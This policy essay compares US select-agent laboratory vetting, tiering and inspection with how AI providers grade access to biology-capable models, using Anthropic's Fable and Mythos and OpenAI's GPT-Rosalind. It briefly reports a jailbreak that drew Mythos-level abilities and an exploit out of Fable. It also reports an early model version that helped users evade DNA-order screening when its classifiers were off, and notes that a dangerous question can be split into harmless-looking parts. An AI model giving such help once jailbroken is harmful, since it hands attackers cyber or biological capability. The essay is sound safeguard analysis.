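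The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, had found a way to get Mythos-level abilities out of Fable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* adds that Amazon's researchers had used Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. In later tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced the exploit. Anthropic had argued from the start that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Much of this reassurance comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, but comparing Fable with weaker models is a reasonable way to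 test whether the jailbreak added any danger.

Even if the danger was real, nationality was a strange way to divide the users. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the order also shut out foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix it. The government most likely chose nationality because the law it had available was export control law, which deals with foreigners and foreign destinations.

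Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that there were about 100 of them. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved organisations.

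In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity, according to the letter quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. Anthropic also trained a new misuse classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

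The government withdrew its nationality rule without Anthropic ever finding a way to apply it. Fable 5 returned for users everywhere because of a better filter and some promises. The stronger model returned first to a list of named organisations, which is much closer to how the select agent programme works. A provider that expects another such order could start recording the nationality of its most trusted users now. Doing the same for the general public would require collecting passports from a very large number of people.

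### Complaints from Russian passport holders

Nationality came up again in October 2026, this time without any known order. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) relayed complaints that the Russian news outlet Meduza had collected from people who said Anthropic suspended their Claude accounts after they submitted Russian identity documents. One subscriber lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. The subscriber reported losing the account immediately after showing a Russian passport, two days after a subscription payment. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported much the same.

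Anthropic has not confirmed why it suspended these accounts. Its published guidance does not list Russian citizenship as a ground for suspension. One user shared a message, supposedly from the company, that cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations and said staff had reviewed them. Nobody has independently confirmed that the message is genuine.

Complaints gathered from social media are weak evidence of a nationality rule, because Russians who passed the check had no reason to post about it. The timing suggests such a rule, but something else about the accounts may have prompted both the identity check and the suspension. Settling the question would require knowing how many Russian passport holders passed, and only Anthropic and its contractor are likely to have that number. A scientist who fails the FBI check, by contrast, can at least look up the nine statutory bars to access.

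### Asking institutions to vouch for researchers

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) is the most developed proposal for involving employers in decisions about AI access. It concerns specialised biological tools, such as models that design proteins, rather than general chatbots. Software can compare a designed protein with known dangerous ones, but it cannot reliably tell whether a truly new protein would be harmful. The paper therefore suggests relying more on a judgement about the user.

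The scheme applies three tiers of checks to each user. In Tier I, a researcher applies through a home institution instead of directly to the company or group that hosts the tool. The institution confirms who the researcher is, looks at the proposed use, checks government exclusion lists and vouches for the application. The host decides which institutions to trust. It might ask whether a university has a biosafety committee or a good compliance record, and would ask for more when the tool is more dangerous. It would also refuse anyone on a sanctions list or convicted under the biological weapons laws.

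Tier II screens what the tool produces. If a design resembles part of a known pathogen, the host can hold it back while a person compares it with the researcher's declared purpose. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, a scientist working on influenza vaccines could continue after a review, because designs for that work naturally resemble pieces of virus. The same designs would get a closer look if they came from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes.

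In Tier III, the host monitors users' behaviour over time, since a series of slightly odd requests can mean more than any one of them. A human must review the case before the host suspends anyone. If an institution keeps vouching for people who misuse the tool, all its researchers could lose access.

The proposal cites the select agent programme as support because that programme also combines federal rules with daily control by institutions. However, the proposal would leave more of the screening to institutions. In the select agent programme, the FBI checks every person against government records, regardless of the laboratory's opinion of them. Under Tier I, the institution and the host would work mainly from published lists, which omit most criminal convictions. Feldman and colleagues do suggest that the government could vet individual users of the riskiest tools, though they expect this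 to be the hardest part to set up.

They admit that the scheme does nothing about tools people can download and run themselves, and that a government with enough money could set up a front institution to vouch for its own agents. They also say nobody yet knows how sensitive the alarms in the second and third tiers should be. A real researcher at a real university could misuse a tool slowly and carefully without attracting attention, and they accept that no access control system fully solves the problem of insiders.

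The Ivins case makes that last limit look more serious. His institution had 28 years of contact with him, medical forms and a strong interest in security, yet it did not act on what it could have learned about one of its own scientists. A university that approves a request for software will usually know much less about the person. It hires people for the quality of their research, and its biosafety committee reviews projects more than people's character. It also has a reason to approve requests, because refusing would upset its staff. The threat of losing access for everyone would make it more careful about whom it vouches for, but could also make it slower to report a problem it finds later. A host could reduce the temptation to delay by being more lenient with institutions that report early.

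Even so, vouching would improve on what AI providers usually have. A university can confirm that someone works in a particular laboratory on a particular disease. Someone who wanted a less restricted model for an attack would first have to get a job or deceive an employer, which is much harder than showing a passport.

### What needs daily contact, and what this means for independent users

Some parts of personnel vetting transfer to an AI service much better than others.

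| Part of vetting | Does it need an employer who sees the person? | What an AI provider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal and immigration records | No | Ask the government to search them, since a private company cannot see most of them |
| Sanctions lists | No | Search them itself once it has a verified name |
| Degrees, past jobs and references | No, but a referee must know the person | Check them itself, at some cost |
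| Changes in mood, conduct or working habits | Yes | Notice changes in what the person asks the model |
| Reports by colleagues | Yes | Rely on the customer's institution |
| Reports by the person concerned | In practice, yes | Ask, without expecting many answers |

The records search does not require daily contact with the person, but it would work less well abroad, and a bar on people who are in the United States unlawfully is irrelevant to a researcher in Nairobi. If a provider vetted the 12,000 specialist users imagined earlier and the FBI's refusal rate held, it would turn away about 50 of them. If the reasons for refusal also matched those in 2024, most would be refused because of a conviction or their immigration status, and few for reasons related to biology.

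A provider can read every question a customer asks, including questions that a manager would never hear about, but unlike an employer, it learns almost nothing about the rest of that person's life. Reading those questions might help a lot in identifying someone who is learning to make a weapon, because learners have to ask. It would help much less with someone like Ivins, who was already an expert and might have had no unusual questions. However, the model would also add less to what an expert like him could already do.

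Independent users have no employer to fill that gap. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outside researcher and take responsibility for what that person does. This could work well for someone who visits the sponsor's laboratory every week. But a sponsor who exchanges only a few emails a year with the researcher knows hardly more about them than the provider does, so the sponsorship is little more than a reference. A provider could reasonably ask how often the two meet.

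Feldman and colleagues argue that few people outside institutions have a good reason to access protein design tools, partly because a design is of little use until a laboratory has tested it. They acknowledge that general-purpose models are different. A freelance programmer who writes software for hospitals, or a journalist checking a claim about a virus, may have good reasons to ask biological questions but nobody to vouch for them.

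A government records check that people could request for themselves would help some of these users. A person could go through it once and show the result to any provider, just as one assessment under the select agent rules supports approvals at several laboratories. No private company can offer this alone, because the government controls the records. Passing would put independent users in roughly the same position as a scientist who has passed the FBI check, with nothing known against them and nobody supervising them. The select agent rules treat that as enough for most agents on the list but not for Tier 1. A provider could likewise accept the check alone for most models, and reserve those it would want used under an employer's supervision for people who have an employer, or a sponsor who actually works with them.

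## Setting different levels of access

Both regimes set different levels of access because a laboratory would waste a lot of effort guarding every germ as closely as Ebola, as would an AI provider if it vetted every customer as closely as it would vet a virologist. The select agent rules grade organisms, toxins and a few kinds of experiment. AI providers mostly grade their customers, then adjust how much the model will answer for each of them.

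### How the pathogen rules grade risk

Most organisms, including some very harmful ones, are not on the select agent list. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is unlisted, so a laboratory can grow it without registering, though other safety rules apply. The requirements increase in steps for anything more tightly controlled.

| Level | Example | What the select agent rules require |
|---|---|---|
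| Unlisted organism | SARS-CoV-2 | Nothing |
| Excluded strain | The Sterne strain of anthrax | Nothing, unless someone restores its virulence |
| Small amount of a toxin | Up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin | No registration, but checks on anyone who receives it |
| Ordinary select agent | Rift Valley fever virus | Registration, FBI checks and inspections |
| Tier 1 agent | Ebola virus | The same, plus suitability assessments and stronger physical security |
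| Restricted experiment | Making a select agent resistant to an important drug | Separate approval for the experiment |

The rules can treat strains of the same species differently. The ordinary anthrax bacterium is a Tier 1 agent. The weakened Pasteur strain had its own entry on the 2024 list, outside Tier 1. The Sterne strain, which vets have long used to vaccinate livestock, is so weak that the programme excludes it completely.

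Anyone can ask for an exclusion for a weakened strain or a less potent form of a toxin. If the Federal Select Agent Program agrees, it posts the decision on its website so that other laboratories can use the same strain without making their own request. The Department of Agriculture's side of the programme received one new request in 2024, for a weakened strain of African swine fever virus, and refused it.

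The exempt amounts apply only to toxins and vary widely. A scientist can hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin without registering, and 1,000 times as much ricin. Exempting toxins by weight makes sense because they cannot multiply, whereas anyone with a few bacterial cells can grow more.

Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories have a separate exception because they cannot choose what is in a patient's sample. If they find a select agent, they do not have to register, but they must report it and say what they did with it. The programme received 1,484 such reports in 2024 from registered and unregistered laboratories.

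Whether an experiment is restricted depends on what a scientist does with an agent. The regulations name three kinds of restricted experiment: giving a select agent resistance to a drug when this could make the disease harder to control, making DNA that codes for an extremely lethal toxin (at present only botulinum toxin qualifies), and combining SARS-CoV-2 with the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak. Even a registered laboratory needs separate approval to do one of these experiments or keep its product. In 2024 the programme received and approved two requests, both to make versions of botulinum toxin. With so few requests, officials can study each one closely. The number may be low because the danger or the paperwork puts scientists off.

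### The 2010 order and later changes to the list

In the programme's first years, the security rules for anthrax were largely the same as those for much less dangerous agents. President Obama set out to change this in July 2010 with Executive Order 13546 (reproduced on CustomsMobile, a legal reference site). His stated reasons were that federal agencies differed in how they supervised and inspected laboratories, and that the cost and complexity of complying could discourage legitimate research.

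The order required the health and agriculture secretaries to designate a Tier 1 for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. They also had to consider shortening the select agent list. Tier 1 was therefore partly meant to spare laboratories working with less dangerous agents, as well as to tighten security at those working with the most dangerous ones.

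A panel drawn from 15 named federal bodies had four months to recommend which agents belonged in Tier 1. The secretaries then had to propose rules within 15 months of the order and finish them within 27 months of it. The rules followed in 2012.

Tier 1 status is based on an agent's risk of misuse. Containment has a separate scale, from biosafety level 1 to level 4. In 2024, 48 of the 65 entities with select agent laboratories at level 2, a fairly ordinary level, were also registered for Tier 1 agents. Botulinum toxin probably explains some of this overlap, because a toxin cannot spread from one worker to another.

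Tier 1, the top level, was meant for exceptional agents. It had only 14 entries on the 2024 list, but the 119 entities registered for them made up 52% of all registered entities. That share has averaged about half since 2015.

The list also changes. Justia's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024* (2024) summarises a Department of Agriculture rule of December 2024 that removed five agents: a downy mildew that attacks crops, African horse sickness virus and three species of *Brucella*. The change took effect on 16 January 2025. Many laboratories had registered for *Brucella*, so the rule removed a common reason for registering. A laboratory that held no other listed agents could tell from the rule that it no longer needed a certificate.

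### OpenAI's three routes for biologists

OpenAI runs three schemes for biologists who need more than its ordinary service allows. All of them work through organisations or research teams, so a scientist working alone has no obvious way to get access.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. An institution requests an application from its account representative, and OpenAI then reviews the institution's biosafety controls, security controls, and intended use of the model. If OpenAI approves the institution, the models may give it more detailed answers on "dual-use" subjects, which could help with both medicine and weapons. The models still block answers associated with weapons or other acute risks, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

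Trusted Access for Biology Research has a public application form and covers OpenAI's mainline models. Applicants must show who they are, that they belong to the organisation and can apply on its behalf, and that the research fits the organisation's mission. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists approved uses, from vaccine development to supervised teaching, but not the subjects on which the model will give approved users fuller answers. An organisation may therefore have to use the model to find out what its approval allows.

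The form also covers channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by the organisation's own staff, and a named person who oversees the access. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. The named person is much like the responsible official at a registered laboratory, but answers to a company and does not need an FBI check. The form mentions staff background checks only "where appropriate".

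GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for the life sciences. It launched in April 2026 for business customers in the United States, including Amgen and Moderna, and opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets three conditions for access: research with a clear public benefit, good governance, and secure systems restricted to approved users. During the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* also required a government ID check and basic information about the business.

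OpenAI now divides GPT-Rosalind into two levels. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for "frontier biological work", and Discovery customers need a further review to use it. Discovery customers get an older model and stricter monitoring, which seems sensible, since OpenAI has done less to check whether it can trust them.

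OpenAI grants GPT-Rosalind approval to an organisation, but this alone does not give anyone access. A verified member of the organisation applies, an owner or administrator accepts the terms, and someone must then give individual users permission in a particular workspace, the shared account through which staff use ChatGPT. API access requires separate approval. At a university, one laboratory's approval does not cover another laboratory. A select agent certificate is similarly narrow. OpenAI also forbids customers from offering GPT-Rosalind to outsiders through their own products.

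OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced free access in October 2026 for academic laboratories that pass its checks. The lead scientist applies, and the laboratory must belong to a US university. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026), reported that the offer covers up to 30 seats for up to 12 months. The plan does not include the API.

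The biodefence route is open to qualified developers worldwide. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers to pay for their access if they are building tools to prevent, detect or respond to outbreaks. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA to catch dangerous ones. Selected US government bodies and allied partners can also apply for access for approved work in public health or biodefence.

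### One model with different limits

A higher level of access used to come with a different model. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training its general model, GPT-5.5, further for biology. GPT-Rosalind-6 was released on 30 October 2026 and is available only at the Research level. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), reporting on OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), explains that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it.

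OpenAI measured the effect with a test of hazardous biological knowledge. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. When refusals did not count as correct, Astra scored 63.3% and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%. Since the two models have the same weights, Astra's lower score presumably comes from its refusals and not from less biological knowledge.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused only 1.8% of the questions, so customers who move to the newer model may find it stricter. Even customers at the highest access level do not get all the information the model could provide. The select agent programme is less restrictive in this respect, because a laboratory approved for Ebola virus can hold the whole virus.

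Anthropic's split between Fable, for the public, and Mythos, for selected organisations, works in a similar way.

Access levels for AI models are more fragile than those for pathogens. A weakened strain of anthrax is less dangerous whoever holds it, but a restricted AI model still has all its abilities, and the restriction lasts only as long as the safeguards work. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI relies partly on training the model to refuse and partly on separate misuse classifiers. Before the model's public release in November 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the same version with different safeguards switched on. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) states that an early version with the classifiers off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

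The versions with all the safeguards on refused throughout, so the weakness did not appear in the form meant for the public. But a provider that relaxes one safeguard to create a new level may have been relying on that safeguard more than it realised. It should test each level separately before offering it to customers.

Some access comes through agreements with governments. The British government is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and *Great Britain*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, lists what three companies have promised. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with access through its biodefence programme. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, technical support and "trusted model access". Google DeepMind made a looser promise, that it "will look to provide" trusted access to its Gemini and specialised science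 models.

### One researcher, three requests

Suppose a vaccine researcher at an American university studies Rift Valley fever, which affects livestock and people. The virus is a select agent but was not in Tier 1 at the end of 2024.

She begins by asking an AI model to summarise recent papers, which the select agent rules do not cover. With an ordinary account, the model will probably answer most of her request, and OpenAI's Discovery level includes literature reviews. But part of the summary might touch on a blocked subject. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian report on an article in TIME, mentions that many chatbots refuse to discuss which mutations help COVID spread. Scientists have published on that question, so a model may withhold information she could read in a library.

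She then asks for help designing a protein that might work in a vaccine. The select agent rules still do not apply while the design is only a computer file, and they may never apply, since a single viral protein cannot cause an infection. An AI provider has to decide whether to help before it answers, and it can no longer assume that only specialised tools can do this work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that GPT-6 models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on designs from GPT-6.2 showed signs of attaching to five targets, although specialised models helped choose which candidates to test. OpenAI's description of Discovery mentions planning experiments but not designing proteins, so the researcher may not know whether she needs Research approval.

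Finally, she wants help with an experiment on the virus itself. The select agent rules for this are strict but clear. Her laboratory's registration must cover both the virus and the work, and she must have passed the FBI check. If the experiment would make the virus resistant to an important drug, she also needs separate approval. None of these requirements apply if she uses MP-12, a weakened vaccine strain that the programme excludes from its rules.

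With an AI service, she can only guess which of her questions will be answered. The service may refuse some of them on an ordinary account and will probably answer more on a Research account, but on either it should refuse anything that looks like work on a weapon. The select agent rules matter only once she wants to handle the virus, while the provider may have to decide what to allow in all three requests.

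OpenAI's published criteria do not mention select agent registration, although registration would be very good evidence that a researcher has a lawful reason to ask about a regulated virus. A provider could ask to see her laboratory's certificate. Showing it would take the laboratory almost no effort, but this option would help few customers, because many biologists never work with a select agent.

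### Why organisms are easier to grade than questions

A laboratory can usually find its level under the select agent rules by looking up the name on a vial's label. If the label is in doubt, a genetic test can identify the organism. The scientist's purpose does not affect the result, and two inspectors should reach the same answer. A laboratory that thinks an organism does not belong on the list can dispute that organism's listing.

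Questions are much harder to sort. Vesti.bg reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told TIME that scientific research and making a biological weapon look very similar. Searching questions for the names of select agents would flag a doctor treating plague and a student writing about the Black Death, since both would mention a Tier 1 agent, but it could miss someone trying to make an unlisted virus more dangerous. A person can also split a dangerous question into several that look harmless.

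A provider can set very different refusal levels for its models. On the same test, OpenAI's models refused 29.2%, 9.4% or 1.8% of the questions. An outsider would have to decide which questions a model ought to refuse before judging whether Astra refuses too much or GPT-Rosalind too little.

The select agent list is clear partly because it leaves so much out, including organisms that nobody has yet thought to add. The rules on restricted experiments cover some of what the list omits, but applying them takes more judgement. For instance, officials must decide whether drug resistance "could compromise the control of the disease agent". They can manage this because they receive about two requests a year. An AI provider must make a similar judgement whenever someone asks a difficult question about biology, so it has to leave nearly all of these decisions to software.

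### Which parts of the grading would work for AI

AI providers can also grade access by risk, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. Without grading, a provider would have to either refuse many real scientists or give detailed help to anyone who asked. But a provider cannot rely on a list of named pathogens to decide what belongs at each level, so its levels will probably always be less precise than those for pathogens.

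The pathogen programme posts each exclusion so that laboratories don't have to ask the same question twice. An AI provider could similarly publish examples of requests that it will answer at each level. The vaccine researcher would then have known whether Discovery covered her protein design. The examples should be clearly acceptable, because an exact description of the boundary would help people get around it.

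A provider could review the most difficult requests case by case, as regulators do with restricted experiments. After a biologist had read the proposal, the provider could approve one project for named people and a fixed period, without giving the whole laboratory a less restricted model. This would take staff time, and a provider would surely receive far more than two requests a year. But it might suit a laboratory that needs sensitive help with a single experiment and ordinary help with everything else.

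Exempting small amounts, as the select agent rules do for toxins, is a poor model for AI. Anyone who has an answer can make as many copies as they like, so an answer is more like a bacterium, which can multiply, than a toxin. A limit on the number of sensitive questions would also fail if one answer gave a person the information they lacked.

Providers should also expect customers to seek the highest level of access even for fairly harmless work. Tier 1 agents bring more security and paperwork, so laboratories have a reason to avoid those they do not need, whereas Research access gives AI customers a newer GPT-Rosalind. Infobae reports that in OpenAI's own tests, success on genomics tasks rose from 16.7% with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to 37.7% with GPT-Rosalind-6, though the test setup differed from the one customers use. Discovery customers remain on the 5.5 model. OpenAI could weaken their incentive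 to seek Research access by giving them the newer model with tighter limits. This would add little danger, since the public can already use the same weights under the name GPT-6 Astra.

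## Inspecting laboratories, monitoring accounts and checking providers

Approval determines who may have access, but not what they do with it. The government monitors this by sending inspectors to laboratories and requiring a form whenever a select agent moves or goes missing. An AI provider can check every request, but it has to find a few dangerous users among an enormous number of harmless ones. Because it does this mostly out of public view, someone else needs to check the provider.

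### What federal inspectors examine

Federal inspectors tour the laboratory, read its documents, interview its staff and fill in checklists. Every laboratory needs a security plan to prevent theft, a biosafety plan to prevent accidents, and an incident response plan. The responsible official must review these plans and test them with drills at least once a year. Anderson-Samways and Acharya see this as a kind of delegation, since the official monitors compliance when no inspector is there.

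The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, most of them to verify that a laboratory was still following the rules.

| Main purpose | What inspectors do | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Check the parts of a registration most likely to have problems, and often whether the laboratory has fixed earlier ones | 141 |
| Renewal | Review the whole facility, usually every three years | 24 |
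| Amendment | Check new rooms or other changes before approving them | 15 |
| Maximum containment | Review laboratories at biosafety level 4 | 9 |
| New registration | Check an applicant before it receives a certificate | 5 |
| Compliance | Concentrate on compliance problems | 2 |
| Total | | 196 |

The 196 inspections averaged roughly one every 14 months for each of the 230 registered entities. CDC carried out 119 alone, APHIS carried out 24 alone, and the two agencies did the other 53 together.

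Inspectors announce some laboratory visits in advance, but others, including many verification visits, are unannounced. Surprise seems to help inspectors find violations. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a 2017 study by Bjork and Sosin of about 2,250 violations, in which unannounced inspections found more high-risk violations than announced ones. Two of the former CDC officials they interviewed said that laboratories could clean up, and even fudge data, before an announced visit. But inspectors may choose to surprise the laboratories they already distrust, which could explain part of the difference in violations.

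After a visit, officials decide how serious each violation is, consult lawyers if necessary and aim to send the laboratory a final report within 30 business days. An internal CDC review, *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, recommended that the agency tell laboratories every year how well it was keeping to its schedule. In 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final reports, 88% of them on time, and took 19 business days on average. A lapse in federal funding that autumn caused 19 of the 20 delays. Every report had been on time in the previous three years.

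If inspectors find something dangerous, they tell the laboratory immediately rather than waiting for the final report, and they send a written notice within 10 business days. The programme sent only two of these urgent notices in 2025.

### Inventories, transfers and losses

Between visits, the government depends heavily on the laboratory's own records. The regulations require an up-to-date inventory of every agent in long-term storage, including who took it out and when. The laboratory must also record who enters rooms with access to the agents. Inspectors can compare the inventory with the contents of the freezer, and the entry log with the list of approved staff. But bacteria and viruses multiply, so a correct count of vials does not prove that nobody has taken a sample.

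Moving an agent to another laboratory requires prior approval on APHIS/CDC Form 2. Only the recipient has to be registered. Of the 231 transfers approved in 2024, 75 came from unregistered senders. These were 53 imports and 22 cases in which a laboratory had found the agent in a diagnostic sample. Laboratories cancelled 47 of the approved transfers before shipment. Approvals have halved since 2015, when there were 463.

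An AI provider cannot control where its answers go, but it can apply the same idea to access. OpenAI, for example, forbids customers from offering GPT-Rosalind to outsiders.

Laboratories, whether registered or not, must immediately report the theft, loss or release of an agent and then complete Form 3. A theft means that someone took the agent without permission, and a loss means that the laboratory cannot account for it. A release means that the agent got past the main containment barriers or that a worker was exposed to it, for example through a needle injury or a bite from an infected animal.

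The programme received nine reports of losses in 2024 and none of thefts. One laboratory later recovered the missing material. The programme attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping, such as using up a vial without updating the inventory. That explanation is only partly reassuring because it relies on the same faulty records. The programme tells the FBI about every loss, as well as other security problems, which in 2024 included a suspected phishing email and a trespasser who did not get into a registered area.

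Releases were much more common, with 273 reports, 190 of them from unregistered bodies. A hospital laboratory, for example, may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and only later discover what was in it. After the year's releases, 945 people received medical checks or treatment, 876 of them at unregistered bodies, but no one became ill from the releases. Most of the known exposures therefore happened in places the programme does not routinely inspect, and it learned of them only because unregistered bodies must also report releases.

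OpenAI requires organisations with trusted access for biology to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A dangerous exchange could also happen on an ordinary account, so a rule on reporting serious incidents should cover ordinary accounts too.

The government also takes confidential reports from the public about safety and security in select agent laboratories. It received one in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015.

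### The live anthrax shipments

In May 2015 a private company found live anthrax spores in a sample that should have contained only dead ones. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah. Dugway killed anthrax with gamma radiation so that other laboratories could use it to develop defences against the disease without registering.

The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) found that Dugway had made 86 batches since 2004 and had issued a "death certificate" for every one. Dugway still had 33 of the batches, and when it retested them, 17 contained live spores. Samples from those 17 had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The Government Accountability Office's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) gives the total as 575 shipments.

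Inspectors had missed the problems at Dugway for years. They came only every two to three years, and they read procedures and checked the condition of the building but did not review how Dugway produced the dead anthrax. According to the Army, laboratories also prepared extensively for announced inspections and tended to cut back their work with select agents while inspectors were there.

A closer inspection might have found many problems. Some staff had manipulated or carelessly prepared documents that certified batches as dead, and managers had repeatedly failed to investigate earlier accidents. When the Army's own investigators sampled the premises in August 2015, they found contamination outside the main containment barriers. CDC suspended Dugway's registration within days.

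Even so, better inspections might not have stopped the shipments. Making certain that a batch contains no live spores requires testing all of it, which would leave nothing to ship. After the discovery, CDC developed the test that exposed the 17 batches, but the Army could not tell whether it would have worked when the batches were new. Some of the damaged spores may have repaired themselves in storage. The Army concluded that no single failure had caused the shipments and that they had not put the public at risk. It had an obvious interest in both conclusions, though it also named 12 of its own people who should perhaps be held accountable.

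Anderson-Samways and Acharya, drawing on a 2015 paper from the health department, describe a worse failure, in which Dugway ignored internal tests showing that too much live anthrax remained. According to the Army report, the original tests found no live anthrax, so the two accounts either conflict or concern different batches. The health department suggested considering independent tests of such material, which would be harder for a laboratory to ignore. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) could not establish how many times laboratories had failed to inactivate a pathogen completely between 2003 and 2015.

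A company that received the anthrax eventually found a problem that years of inspections had missed. Checking an AI provider's written policies could also miss problems. SecureBio found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra by testing versions of the model with different safeguards switched on, and might never have found it by reading OpenAI's description of those safeguards.

### How providers monitor accounts

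AI providers rely mainly on misuse classifiers, which scan requests and answers and flag or block those that appear to break the rules. These classifiers have to be fast and cheap to run because they process so much traffic. OpenAI described two automated stages for ChatGPT Agent. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower, more expensive model then assessed whether the answer was safe to show. Only a small part of the traffic went through the second stage.

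Providers also look at how an account is used over time, as Feldman and colleagues propose for biological design tools. The account's history may make a question more worrying or explain why the user asked it.

People review some of the cases the software flags. A reviewer can notice that a worrying passage comes from a novel or a safety manual, and can ask a colleague who knows the science. But reviewers are much slower than a classifier, so the provider has to choose carefully which cases to send them.

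Providers need records to review patterns of use. They generally delete ordinary API records after a limited period and keep flagged ones for longer. Some business customers negotiate shorter periods, often because they handle medical or commercial secrets. This is reasonable for a hospital, but it makes slow misuse harder to notice. Select agent laboratories must keep their records for three years. A provider could reasonably require longer retention from customers who want a less restricted biology model, without changing other customers' terms.

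Monitoring is harder when a customer builds the model into its own product and many people send requests through one account. OpenAI asks these customers to attach a code to each user's requests, so that it can tell users apart without knowing their names. If one user's requests look dangerous, OpenAI can ask the customer about that user instead of suspecting everyone on the account.

### Why most flags are false

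Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 are malicious. Its classifier flags 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 9 of the 10 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 will be correct.

Innocent users outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false flags than true ones. Reviewing 10,000 false flags at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, so an error rate of 1% would flag 12 million innocent people.

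The calculation also assumes that 1% is the error rate per user. If the classifier made a mistake on 1% of requests, and its mistakes were independent, a person who sent 100 requests would have a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. A provider that quotes a low error rate should therefore say whether it applies to requests or people.

Monitoring a smaller group reduces the work, but the flags become more reliable only if malicious users make up a larger share of that group. The table shows the same classifier applied to different groups.

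| Group the provider monitors | Malicious users | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 users | 10 | 9 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10,000 users picked at random | 0.1 on average | 0.09 | About 100 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10,000 people who request sensitive biology, before vetting | 10 | 9 | About 100 | 1 in 12 |
| The same group after vetting removes 8 malicious users | 2 | 1.8 | About 100 | 1 in 57 |

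The last two rows assume that all 10 malicious users apply for the less restricted biology model. This probably overstates the number who would apply, but they would have a reason to if the ordinary model refused to help them. A reviewer could check the 100 or so flags in the vetted group in less than a week, and would have time to spend longer on each.

Vetting reduces the share of flags that are correct from 1 in 12 to 1 in 57, because it has already removed most of the people the classifier is meant to find. The classifier looks worse even though the vetting has worked, so the share of later flags that are correct is a poor way to judge vetting.

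The 1% error rate may also be too low for this group, since biologists ask about pathogens as part of their jobs. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would produce about 500 false flags in the vetted group, and only one flag in 280 would be correct. Comparing requests with each researcher's declared project might reduce the number of false flags.

The other 990,000 people would still use the ordinary model, where the provider can block a suspicious request without investigating the person who sent it. If the provider blocks a request by mistake, the user doesn't get an answer, which is annoying but much less serious than an accusation.

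The provider can also run a second classifier on everyone the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and the two classifiers' errors were independent, about 8 malicious users and 100 innocent ones would remain flagged. One flag in 13 would then be right, though the provider would miss about 2 of the 10 malicious users instead of 1. In practice the gain would be smaller, because when one classifier wrongly flags a harmless question, the other is likely to do the same.

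### How independent the federal inspectors are

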